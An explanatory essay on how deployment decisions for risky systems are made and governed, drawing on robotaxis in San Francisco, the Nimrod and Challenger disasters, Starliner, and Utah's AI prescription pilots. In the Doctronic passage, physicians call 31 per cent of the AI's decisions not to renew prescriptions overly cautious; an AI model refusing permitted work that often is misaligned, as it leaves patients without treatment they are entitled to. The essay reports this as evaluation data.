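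Sponsors can also limit a panel by choosing the question it answers. In November 2025 six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if an agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see most value. These questions did not include the words "if any", which the Australian question used to invite jurors to say no, and Meta mentions no commitment to follow the answers.

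The effect of deliberation on opinion can be hard to distinguish from other influences, such as a news story during the same week. For an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67. The Australian jury had no control group.

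### Three groups and one limit

Even after careful deliberation, people may still want different limits. Suppose a city has to decide how many times a year robotaxis may block a fire engine or ambulance before their operator loses its permission. A stricter limit means a smaller service. Three groups have a say, and each would rather have no robotaxis than a limit above twice its ideal:

| Group | Ideal limit | Prefers no service above |
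|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 9 | 18 |
| Other residents | 14 | 28 |
| People who hope to ride | 30 | 60 |

If each group has one vote, the limit is the median, 14, because two of the three groups prefer it to any lower number and two prefer it to any higher one.

Under a veto rule, any group can block a limit looser than its own ideal, so the firefighters alone set the limit, at 9.

A bargaining rule looks for a compromise that leaves every group better off than having no service. The best-known version, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the option with the highest product of the groups' gains. If a group with ideal limit *t* values a limit *x* at *x*(2*t* − *x*), which is zero when there is no service and highest at the group's ideal, the rule maximises

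*x*³(18 − *x*)(28 − *x*)(60 − *x*)

The maximum is at *x* = 12.

The same opinions therefore produce a limit of 9, 12 or 14 depending on the rule, so whoever chooses the rule makes part of the decision. The rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. Under the median, the riders gain nothing by pretending to want 300, but under the bargaining rule, the firefighters could claim that their ideal is 6.5 and pull the compromise down to about 9, which is what they really want.

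The result also depends on whether groups or individuals vote. If individuals vote and most of them hope to ride, the median rises to 30, a limit at which the other two groups would rather have no robotaxis at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public should also decide how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. The paper places the decision whether to use AI in a setting at all before every other collective decision about a system.

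### What ARIA's six teams have produced

Under the original plan for Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, stakeholders would deliberate and then make go/no-go decisions. The programme's £3.4m call for proposals asked for methods of deliberating about specifications, bargaining over differences people could not resolve, and eliciting "societal risk curves", the F-N curves that regulators use for accidents with many deaths. The programme chose six teams, whose published work so far contains more theory than public deliberation.

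*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), from Markus Brill's team, has come closest to a usable rule for combining preferences. It treats public consent as a list of options that society would tolerate, from which someone chooses later. It gives three reasons to remove an option from the list: too few people approve of it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

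Their preferred rule is the approval-weighted veto core. To apply it to the robotaxi groups, suppose the groups are equal in size, the options are limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and a group approves of any limit it prefers to no service. A simple majority rejects only 30. Under the new rule, objectors can block an option if the ratio of objectors to approvers exceeds the share of options that are no better for them than that option. At a limit of 25, the firefighters object and the other two groups approve, so the ratio is 1/2. Only 25 and 30 are no better for the firefighters than 25, so the share is 2/6 and they can block it. At 20, the ratio is still 1/2 but the share is 3/6, so 20 stays.

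Dong and colleagues then add a step that keeps only the options with unanimous approval, if there are any. That leaves 5, 10 and 15, and an official would still have to choose among them.

Under this rule, a minority's power to block options grows faster than its size. A tenth of the voters can be sure of blocking about 11 per cent of the options, and 40 per cent of the voters can block about 67 per cent. Dong and colleagues compared rules on five datasets, one of which has 319 cases where people judged AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 of those cases, majority approval allowed an answer that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional veto. In 52 of the 319, a pure minority veto allowed an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. The combined rule provably avoids both outcomes. The analysis assumes that people report their views honestly, and none of the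 datasets is about a limit on deaths.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company could prove that software meets a specification without revealing the software. The method combines a formal certificate of correctness with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without disclosing the details behind it. Residents who had agreed on a limit could then check whether a company complied with it, even if the company kept its code secret. They would still need a separate way to agree on the limit.

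The Institute for Law & AI team starts from rules that legislatures have already made. In August 2025 it brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge to discuss AI agents that refuse to break the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that democratically enacted law is a much more legitimate source of constraints than moral principles from outside the law. Relying on existing law is also the form of participation that takes the least effort, since voters have already had a say. But they acknowledge that designers would have to choose between the letter of a law and its purpose. Laws also rarely set a limit on harms such as the number of ambulances blocked.

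The other three teams have published less that bears directly on risk limits. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute lead one team and co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for "thick" models of value that would distinguish what people care about from their passing preferences. Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation is designing ways for the public to deliberate about formal safety specifications. Its framework for judging how democratic an AI decision is, which Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) set out in *Democratic AI is Possible*, predates the grant. The Centre for Future Generations was to study the governance of AI research organisations, but does not seem to have published results from the project. The centre has announced that a new body called Arq will continue its work on advanced AI (*CFG's Advanced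 AI programme finds a new home*).

No team appears to have obtained an F-N curve, or any other numerical limit, from members of the public. Such a limit would be the most useful result for someone running a deployment gate, but it may also be the hardest to get.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

San Francisco's officials had detailed local evidence about a risk from driverless cars and could present it at a public hearing, but they had no vote on whether to allow the service. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission, whose members the governor appoints, decides whether they may carry passengers. In 2023, Waymo and Cruise asked the commission for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

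The city's transport agencies and its fire department objected. The fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis got in its crews' way, for example by driving into emergency scenes or stopping in front of fire engines. The city wanted the service to grow in stages, with better incident reporting. Commission staff had already published draft approvals in May. On 10 August, after hours of public comment in which disabled people spoke on both sides, the commissioners voted three to one to approve both companies. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been managing counsel at Cruise until he joined the commission. He said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

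The next night about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. On 17 August a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine that was heading to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

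Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said it had not seen the part with the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that the staff had meant to show the whole video but that a poor internet connection may have interfered. It also concluded that the staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. The commission suspended its own permission the same day. In 2024 Cruise admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash, and in December of that year General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

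The city's evidence predicted the blocked streets and the trouble with fire engines, which followed within a week. It did not predict the October injury, because a list of obstructed fire crews gives little indication of what a car will do with someone trapped underneath it. It also did not predict that Cruise would conceal the dragging. The list did not compare robotaxis with human drivers, who block fire engines too, so it could not show whether robotaxis were worse per mile.

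Refusing the expansion might not have prevented the injury either. Cruise already had permission to run driverless cars in the city, and the August vote mainly let it charge more passengers at more times. A refusal would also have held back Waymo, which received the same permission that day and has kept it. The city's request for gradual growth was the stronger part of its case, since fewer cars would have put fewer people at risk while everyone learned how the cars behaved.

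The DMV and the commission still decide whether robotaxis may operate. A bill to give cities more control over them failed in 2024. Another 2024 bill became law, and since July 2026 police have been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks traffic rules. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. San Francisco's fire department can clear robotaxis from a street during a fire, but it has no vote on whether they may operate in the city.

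## Examining the evidence and holding the decision meeting

California's commissioners expanded San Francisco's robotaxi service without the data to compare the cars with human drivers. A commission that treated missing data as a reason to wait would have refused the expansion on the same evidence. Such rules can decide the outcome, so whoever runs a gate should set them, and settle what the decider will read, before the meeting.

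### The decider's file

Suppose the ambulance service's chief executive has to decide whether to switch on the emergency-call AI. The file should contain seven things:

| Part of the file | Example for the emergency-call AI |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version, used with a nurse who rechecks low-ranked calls, causes at most one death in 50 years per control room |
| Argument | Why the tests and the nurse's checks together support that figure |
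| Evidence | Results on 40,000 recorded calls, broken down by type of caller |
| Assumptions | A nurse is on duty at all hours, and a named manager is responsible for the rota |
| Known failures | The AI underrates cardiac arrests four times as often on text-relay calls |
| Dissenting opinions | A dispatcher's note about callers who cannot speak |
| Other options | Keep the old software, run a silent trial, or use the AI only by day |

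The people who assemble the file usually want approval, so they tend to be thorough about the claim and the evidence for it and brief about everything else. The chief executive can partly correct for this by hearing about failures and objections directly from the testers who found the failures and the people who raised the objections.

People who consider only approval or rejection may miss an easy way to learn more. In a silent trial, the AI ranks real calls but dispatchers don't see its rankings. Suppose the AI would save four lives a year across the 30 control rooms. Delaying its use for a three-month trial would then lead to one more death on average. If the trial has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise stay hidden, it is worth holding only if that fault would have killed more than ten people before anyone noticed. That is possible if all 30 rooms have the same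 fault and the deaths look like ordinary cardiac arrests, but it isn't obvious. The file should include the estimate so that people can argue about it.

### The BIG Argument as a template

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set the goals, and operators, who knew their plants best, had to show how they met those goals. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adapts the format to AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case should weigh safety against other values such as privacy, connect social and technical evidence, and build on established safety practice.

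The template has an ethical argument at the top, supported by an argument about the whole system, which rests on arguments about the system's AI models.

The ethical argument has to show that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy fall equitably on everyone affected, and in particular that no group bears the risk without getting any benefit. The emergency-call AI would have trouble meeting this condition for deaf callers who phone through a text relay, even if it reduced the total number of deaths.

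The system argument covers the AI together with its users and equipment, both inside its operating domain and when conditions move outside it. Making this argument requires knowledge of how people really work, which Habli and colleagues illustrate with an example from intensive care. The written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives an intravenous drug. In an emergency, though, the nurse may give the drug on a doctor's instruction, and the doctor writes the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required the prescription first would comply with the procedure but delay the drug.

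For a model trained to do one job, the writer has to justify the training data, tests and performance targets. The case for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, needs an argument about its dangerous capabilities and safeguards. If the company built the emergency-call AI on a language model, the case would need both. Habli and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier models have mostly considered capabilities apart from any particular deployment.

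A template helps a reader notice missing topics, but a determined writer can fill every part of it with weak evidence. Someone must also still choose the risk limit, and Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. They also report a more basic criticism, that nobody has robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Industries have adopted them mainly because the idea seems sensible.

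### How an assessor attacks a safety case

An independent assessor who follows the writer's reasoning from beginning to end is likely to find it persuasive, so it is better to start by listing ways the main claim could be false and then check whether the case rules them out.

In an example from Habli and colleagues, a satellite service for detecting wildfires is required to identify 95 per cent of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area. Suppose the instrument captures only 60 per cent of fires, because of cloud and the time between passes. The service could then meet the requirement while finding 57 per cent of all fires. The test result would be correct, but it would not support a claim that fire crews will hear about nearly every fire.

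Another requirement limits false alerts to the rate of an existing service, which averages 52 a month. If crews keep the old service and add the new one, they could get 104 a month. A full safety case might well deal with both problems, but an assessor should check that it does.

The assessor can also question the evidence. If the test images all came from one dry summer, or if the people who built the detector also decided which images contained fires, the 95 per cent figure may not be reliable. The most direct challenge is to look for a counterexample, for instance by testing the detector on small fires under heavy smoke.

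The BIG template marks the places where the writer has to justify confidence with a separate argument, such as the list of hazards. The writer must explain how the team generated, reviewed and updated this list, because the rest of the case does not address hazards that nobody thought of.

Two assessors who work separately can estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second assessor found half of the first one's flaws, so a reasonable guess is that the second finds about half of all flaws, which puts the total at

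12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two assessors have found 16 flaws between them, so about 4 remain. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both assessors will find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so the number remaining is probably higher.

The assessor should then say how confident they are in the whole case, not only in its parts. If the case needs five claims to be true and the assessor has a 5 per cent doubt about each, the chance that at least one is false could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if they would all fail together, to 25 per cent. It is about 23 per cent if the claims are independent. A decider who reads "95 per cent confident" five times may easily think the whole case is 95 per cent certain.

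It also helps to say which claim contributes most of the doubt. If it is the claim that a nurse will always recheck low-ranked calls, the service can examine a month of rotas for much less than another round of model testing would cost.

### Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

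BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), the barrister who led the official inquiry, found that a better safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. He reported that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete.

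The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look hard for evidence that it wasn't.

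Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed because the aircraft had changed. In-flight refuelling equipment became a permanent fitting only in 1989, so the earlier years provided little evidence about fuel escaping during refuelling.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not help much. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes a ministry that accepted BAE Systems' work with little challenge, and repeats Haddon-Cave's complaint that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked intelligent questions. QinetiQ's involvement may even have done harm, since officials are less likely to check something themselves once they see that an adviser has approved it. The ministry was also under pressure from reorganisation and funding cuts in the same years, which Haddon-Cave mentioned in a speech that the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *"Piper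 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*.

The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. The review suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers. Organisations can easily adopt a new name without changing anything else, but the ambulance service could apply the idea by paying its assessor to make the strongest case against the emergency-call AI.

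### Waymo's release decisions

Setting the pass mark before anyone sees the results also protects against deciding first and finding reasons later. Waymo says it does this for its driverless taxis, but this is the company's own account, and readers can't tell from its papers how closely it follows the process when a launch is late.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that each readiness decision covers a specific configuration of the driving system in a specific deployment, such as residential streets with a 25 mph limit. Waymo makes a new decision when it upgrades the software, introduces a new vehicle or expands into new conditions, and the performance criteria vary accordingly. If Waymo has not established that the system is ready, it delays the change while it addresses the critical issues. It also has a tiered process for analysing safety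 problems that arise on the road.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the tests. Engineers collect situations in which another road user suddenly creates a danger, such as a car pulling out of a side street. They run each candidate version of the software through these situations in simulation and measure collisions and serious injuries. They combine the results and compare them with acceptance criteria based on a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo also compares these results with those from its other methods, and may change the scope or scale of driverless operation as a result.

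A combined result can hide a problem. Suppose the model driver would crash in 200 of 1,000 simulated situations and the software in only 150, so the software passes easily. But suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car in 50 of those situations, and the model driver hits the child in 10 of them and the software in 20. A reviewer who saw only the totals would approve software that is twice as likely to hit the child in that situation.

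Waymo could set a separate limit for each type of situation, but with 40 types and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about two would fail by chance even if the software were no worse than the driver. It is better to choose a few important groups in advance, such as children and people in wheelchairs. No limit helps with a situation missing from the collection, so a test like this would have exposed the Cruise car's dangerous reaction to a woman trapped underneath it only if someone had thought to include that case.

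### The *Challenger* teleconference

Engineers and managers had no agreed limit on how cold it could be when they argued about launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged some of the rings on earlier flights. On 27 January 1986, NASA called off that day's launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, then learned that the next morning would be much colder than at any previous launch. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time.

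That evening they held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida:

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.45 pm | Thiokol's engineers present their charts. Robert Lund, their vice-president, recommends not launching if the O-rings are colder than 53°F (12°C) |
| Before 10.30 pm | George Hardy of Marshall says he is appalled, but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy asks whether Thiokol wants him to wait until April |
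| About 10.30 pm | Thiokol asks for five minutes to confer in private and takes about 30. A senior manager tells Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer |
| About 11 pm | Thiokol returns and recommends launching |
| 11.45 pm | Thiokol faxes the signed recommendation |
| 11.38 am | *Challenger* launches. It breaks up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board |

The Online Ethics Center attributes Lund's reversal to pressure from NASA and from Thiokol's management. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued against the launch, testified that they had to prove it was unsafe. In a normal review, they would have had to prove that it was safe.

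The Thiokol engineers could not prove that the launch was unsafe. The coldest launch so far, at 53°F, had leaked the most hot gas past the rings, but a launch at 75°F had leaked too. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to introduce a new launch condition the night before a launch. His complaint had some merit, and the engineers could not answer it with their charts, because the charts compared only the flights on which rings had been damaged.

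Investigators later compared all the flights. In the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, they reported damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

C(7,4) ÷ C(24,4) = 35 ÷ 10,626 ≈ 1 in 300

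where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four flights out of *n*. Anyone at the teleconference could have made this comparison from existing records. But even this would not have told them what would happen at around 30°F, because no shuttle had launched at anything close to that temperature. Under the normal rule, the lack of data would have stopped the launch. Under the rule that the participants applied in effect, it allowed the launch to go ahead.

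Marshall's managers did not tell the senior officials who approved the launch about the argument. The Rogers Commission found that those officials also did not know about the recent O-ring problems or Thiokol's original written advice, and did not clearly understand another contractor's worry about ice on the launch pad. The Commission thought they would very probably have refused to launch if they had known everything.

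### The normalization of deviance

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied corporate misconduct, expected to find misconduct at NASA. In her 1996 book on the launch, she concluded instead that the managers had mostly followed the rules. She explained the decision by the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept a departure from what the design allows because nothing terrible has happened yet.

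The booster's design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When damage first appeared in 1981, engineers analysed it, decided that a margin of safety remained and classified it as an acceptable risk. They then used the accepted damage as the baseline for judging later cases, some of which were worse.

This can happen at any gate that compares each proposal with the last one. Suppose the ambulance service approves every update to the emergency-call AI that misses at most 10 per cent more cardiac arrests than the previous version. After seven updates, the AI could miss almost twice as many as the original, even though every update passed the test. Comparing each version with the original limit prevents this.

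Critics of Vaughan often say that her theory explains the years before the launch better than the night before it. Boisjoly and his colleagues had not come to regard the danger as normal. They objected strongly, and managers overruled them at a time when NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year. Blaming an organisation's culture can also make it hard to hold any individual responsible. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept opposing the launch that night, and later accused some NASA and Thiokol staff of being untruthful after the disaster.

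Vaughan's defenders can reply that people who lie after a disaster may not have foreseen it, and that years of accepting damage had made the managers unwilling to stop a launch without numbers. Her theory seems to explain why the warning sounded weak to them, but it doesn't excuse their failure to pass it on.

### Starliner

In 2024 NASA faced another decision about a spacecraft with an uncertain fault, this time with a crew already in orbit. Boeing's Starliner took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach. The crew flew the spacecraft manually while controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and it docked safely.

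Engineers spent about two months on tests and analysis but could not quantify the risk that more thrusters would fail on the way home, so NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. The astronauts stayed on the station until March 2025, when they returned in a SpaceX Dragon capsule.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised the decision. The panel, which advises NASA and Congress, said NASA had presumed the flight was risky and demanded proof that it was safe. That was the rule Boisjoly had expected in 1986. The panel had wondered early on whether NASA would seriously consider using Dragon, and was pleased that it did.

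Even in this favourable account, the panel found that people had been unclear about who could decide what. Boeing had run a meeting to assess the data, and a NASA-led board had then asked for more analysis, but the relationship between the meeting and the board was ambiguous. The panel also could not tell how anyone had decided to waive a requirement for backup thrusters on the crew capsule, apparently without the data to justify the waiver. The panel worried that decisions about risk could pass to contractors by accident.

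The decision to return Starliner without its crew was not too cautious, even though the capsule landed safely in September 2024. The Space Review reported at the time that none of the problems during the return would have stopped the astronauts from returning safely, but a thruster on the crew capsule had failed, leaving no backup for one direction of control. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes NASA's later investigation, which concluded that losing the one remaining thruster would have killed a crew.

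NASA published that investigation in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had been allowed to influence engineering and operational decisions. The investigators had interviewed 66 people, and their account of the meetings is much less flattering than the panel's:

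- Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe.
- Some thought that people at Boeing and in NASA's own programme presented data so optimistically that it amounted to lobbying, which discouraged dissent.
- Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one turned out to be the meeting that decided.
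- Technical teams said they did not have enough time to evaluate the data, and several people described shouting.

Both accounts may be partly right. Senior officials could have demanded proof of safety at the end, while engineers in earlier meetings felt pressure in the opposite direction. The panel had observed the formal reviews, but the investigators heard from people at many levels, so the investigators' account is probably better evidence of what ordinary meetings were like.

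The panel later became more critical as well. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel believed NASA should have declared a mishap or a serious close call during the flight. Because NASA did not, staff at NASA and Boeing were confused about who had the authority to decide and who was responsible for the risk. The panel has asked NASA to require timely declarations.

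NASA probably reached the right decision despite these meetings, and having Dragon available made that much easier. NASA could justify using a capsule with a good record without anyone having to prove that Starliner would fail. If Starliner had been the only way home, the same participants would have had to compare its risk with the risk of a much longer stay, and it is unclear how well they would have done.

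### A procedure for the meeting

These cases suggest a procedure for important decisions, such as the first approval of the emergency-call AI. It would be excessive for routine ones, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

One named person decides, in this case the ambulance service's chief executive. The invitation states that the decision will be made at this meeting and lists the options. Everyone receives the file a week beforehand. Before any discussion, each participant privately writes down which option they favour and how likely they think a serious failure is in the first year. This gives the chief executive opinions that the most confident speaker has not yet influenced.

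The independent assessor speaks first and presents the strongest case against approval. Anyone else with an objection follows, starting with the most junior, because a dispatcher is unlikely to contradict the medical director who has just spoken. The company and the project manager then reply, and the chief executive gives an opinion last. Letting the critics speak first is fair to the project team, because the team wrote most of the file and everyone has already read its side.

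The people who want to deploy the system must show that it meets the agreed risk limit under the conditions in which the service will use it. If the evidence doesn't cover some of those conditions, such as calls from children, the chief executive should either exclude them from the approval or wait for evidence that does.

Since delay can also kill people, the rule needs an exception. If the project team shows that the AI is very probably safer than the present software, anyone who wants to delay should have to say what they would learn by waiting and how many people might die in the meantime. This exception would not have helped *Challenger*'s managers justify the launch, since waiting for a warmer day would have taken time and money but would not have killed anyone.

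Only a few people should have a veto. Suppose each holder would wrongly block 5 per cent of good systems, independently of the others. With eight holders, the chance that at least one of them blocks a good system is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34 per cent

Two veto holders would block about 10 per cent. For the emergency-call AI, the two could be the independent assessor and someone who represents callers. Each can use the veto only on grounds agreed in advance, such as missing evidence about a group of callers, and must say in writing what evidence would remove the objection. Only the service's board, not the chief executive, can overrule a veto, and it must first hear from the person who used the veto and publish its reasons.

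People with a veto may change their minds, but they have to say what new evidence persuaded them. Lund would have struggled to do so in 1986, because he reversed his recommendation after half an hour of private discussion, without any new tests. The chair should also ask each objector by name whether the objection still stands. When a Marshall manager asked the whole teleconference if anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke, although several of Thiokol's engineers still opposed it.

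The record should include the approved version and use, the evidence and assumptions behind the decision, the options the chief executive rejected and why, and any objections. The chief executive signs it the same day and sends a copy to the board.

The record should also include the private forecasts. Serious failures are too rare to show within a few years whose estimates were good, so participants should also predict something common, such as how many of the AI's low-ranked calls the nurses will move up in the first month. If the nurses move up three times as many as anyone predicted, the service will know within weeks that it misjudged the AI's performance when approving it.

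## Attaching conditions and withdrawing permission

Learning within weeks that an approval was a mistake helps only if someone can still narrow or withdraw it. The ambulance service's chief executive can prepare for this by approving the emergency-call AI with conditions. The approval could be limited to experienced dispatchers, three of the 30 control rooms, or 200 calls a day. It could take effect in stages, require regular reports and expire after a year. It could also require the service to seek approval again after specified changes, such as a new underlying model.

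Limits on users, places and volume reduce the harm if the approval turns out to be wrong, but they reduce the benefit too. If the AI would save four lives a year across 30 control rooms, running it in only three for the first year would save about 3.6 fewer lives than a full launch. An expiry date means that people who want to keep the system have to argue for continuing it, instead of leaving those who doubt it to argue for stopping it.

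### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah let the health care company Nolla Health use AI to diagnose milder acne and write new prescriptions for it, subject to nearly all of these kinds of condition. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), about an earlier Utah pilot, explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

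The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla permission for 12 months from launch and covers only the service described in its proposal. Any amendment to the proposal needs every party's signature, and Nolla cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. Under exclusions that the office calls hard stops, the AI must turn away or pass to a human anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

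In stage 1, two Utah physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Once the physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and it has missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases", Nolla can apply for stage 2, in which physicians review prescriptions weekly after the fact. In stage 3, they audit at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, put the boundaries between the stages at the 100th and 500th patients, though the office's wording suggests that stage 1 may last longer.

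If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the 3/*n* rule would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the serious error rate at about 3 per cent. After 500 cases without one, the bound would be 0.6 per cent, which could still mean 60 serious errors among the next 10,000 patients. Utah can tolerate that uncertainty because the wrong acne cream seldom does lasting damage. The same 500 cases would be poor evidence that an AI could safely prescribe heart drugs.

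An allergic reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 500 patients. Inflammation can look different on dark skin, and if 30 of the 500 patients have dark skin, the upper bound for them is still about 10 per cent.

Reviewing more cases would not expose every harm. Clindamycin, an antibiotic on Nolla's list, encourages resistant bacteria when widely used, but no physician can see that effect in a single prescription. Someone who doesn't yet know she is pregnant will pass the pregnancy check. If the reviewing physicians see only the photographs and answers that the AI saw, a misleading photograph can lead both to the same mistake, and the record will show agreement.

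### Results from Utah's earlier pilot

Nolla does not seem to have published results yet. The nearest evidence comes from Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs in Utah. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians called 31 per cent of the AI's decisions not to renew overly cautious.

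Doctronic's own physicians did this review, although the state has since started an independent one. The 97 per cent figure is also biased upward, because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated. A second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to work independently, and points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

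A 9 per cent disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians disagree with one another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly calls for companies to publish both rates, along with the results that let them move to a new stage.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. This schedule protects patients from a rush to prove the product's value, but officials may have to decide whether to reduce physician review before they know what patients gain in return.

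### Writing a withdrawal rule before release

Participants such as Nolla must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The AI's independent prescribing then pauses immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Pausing after a single event is acceptable because patients can still get treatment. But the company has to learn of the event first, and a patient with a bad reaction may see another doctor and never tell Nolla.

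A single death would be a poor trigger for switching off the emergency-call AI, because engineers expect about one every 20 months across the 30 rooms even if the AI works exactly as promised. Three deaths in a year would be much stronger evidence of a fault, since the chance of that many would otherwise be about 2 per cent, but nobody should wait for the third. It is better to watch for a more common event that happens before people die, such as a nurse moving a low-ranked call up the list.

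Suppose nurses in each room normally move up 20 calls a week, and the number varies only by chance. A threshold of 30 would produce about 34 false alarms a year across the 30 rooms, and managers would soon ignore them. A threshold of 35 would produce about two. If the AI's mistakes doubled in one room, that room would still have about an 80 per cent chance of reaching 35 each week.

| Part of the rule | For the emergency-call AI |
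|---|---|
| Signal | Low-ranked calls that nurses move up, per room per week |
| Threshold | 35 or more |
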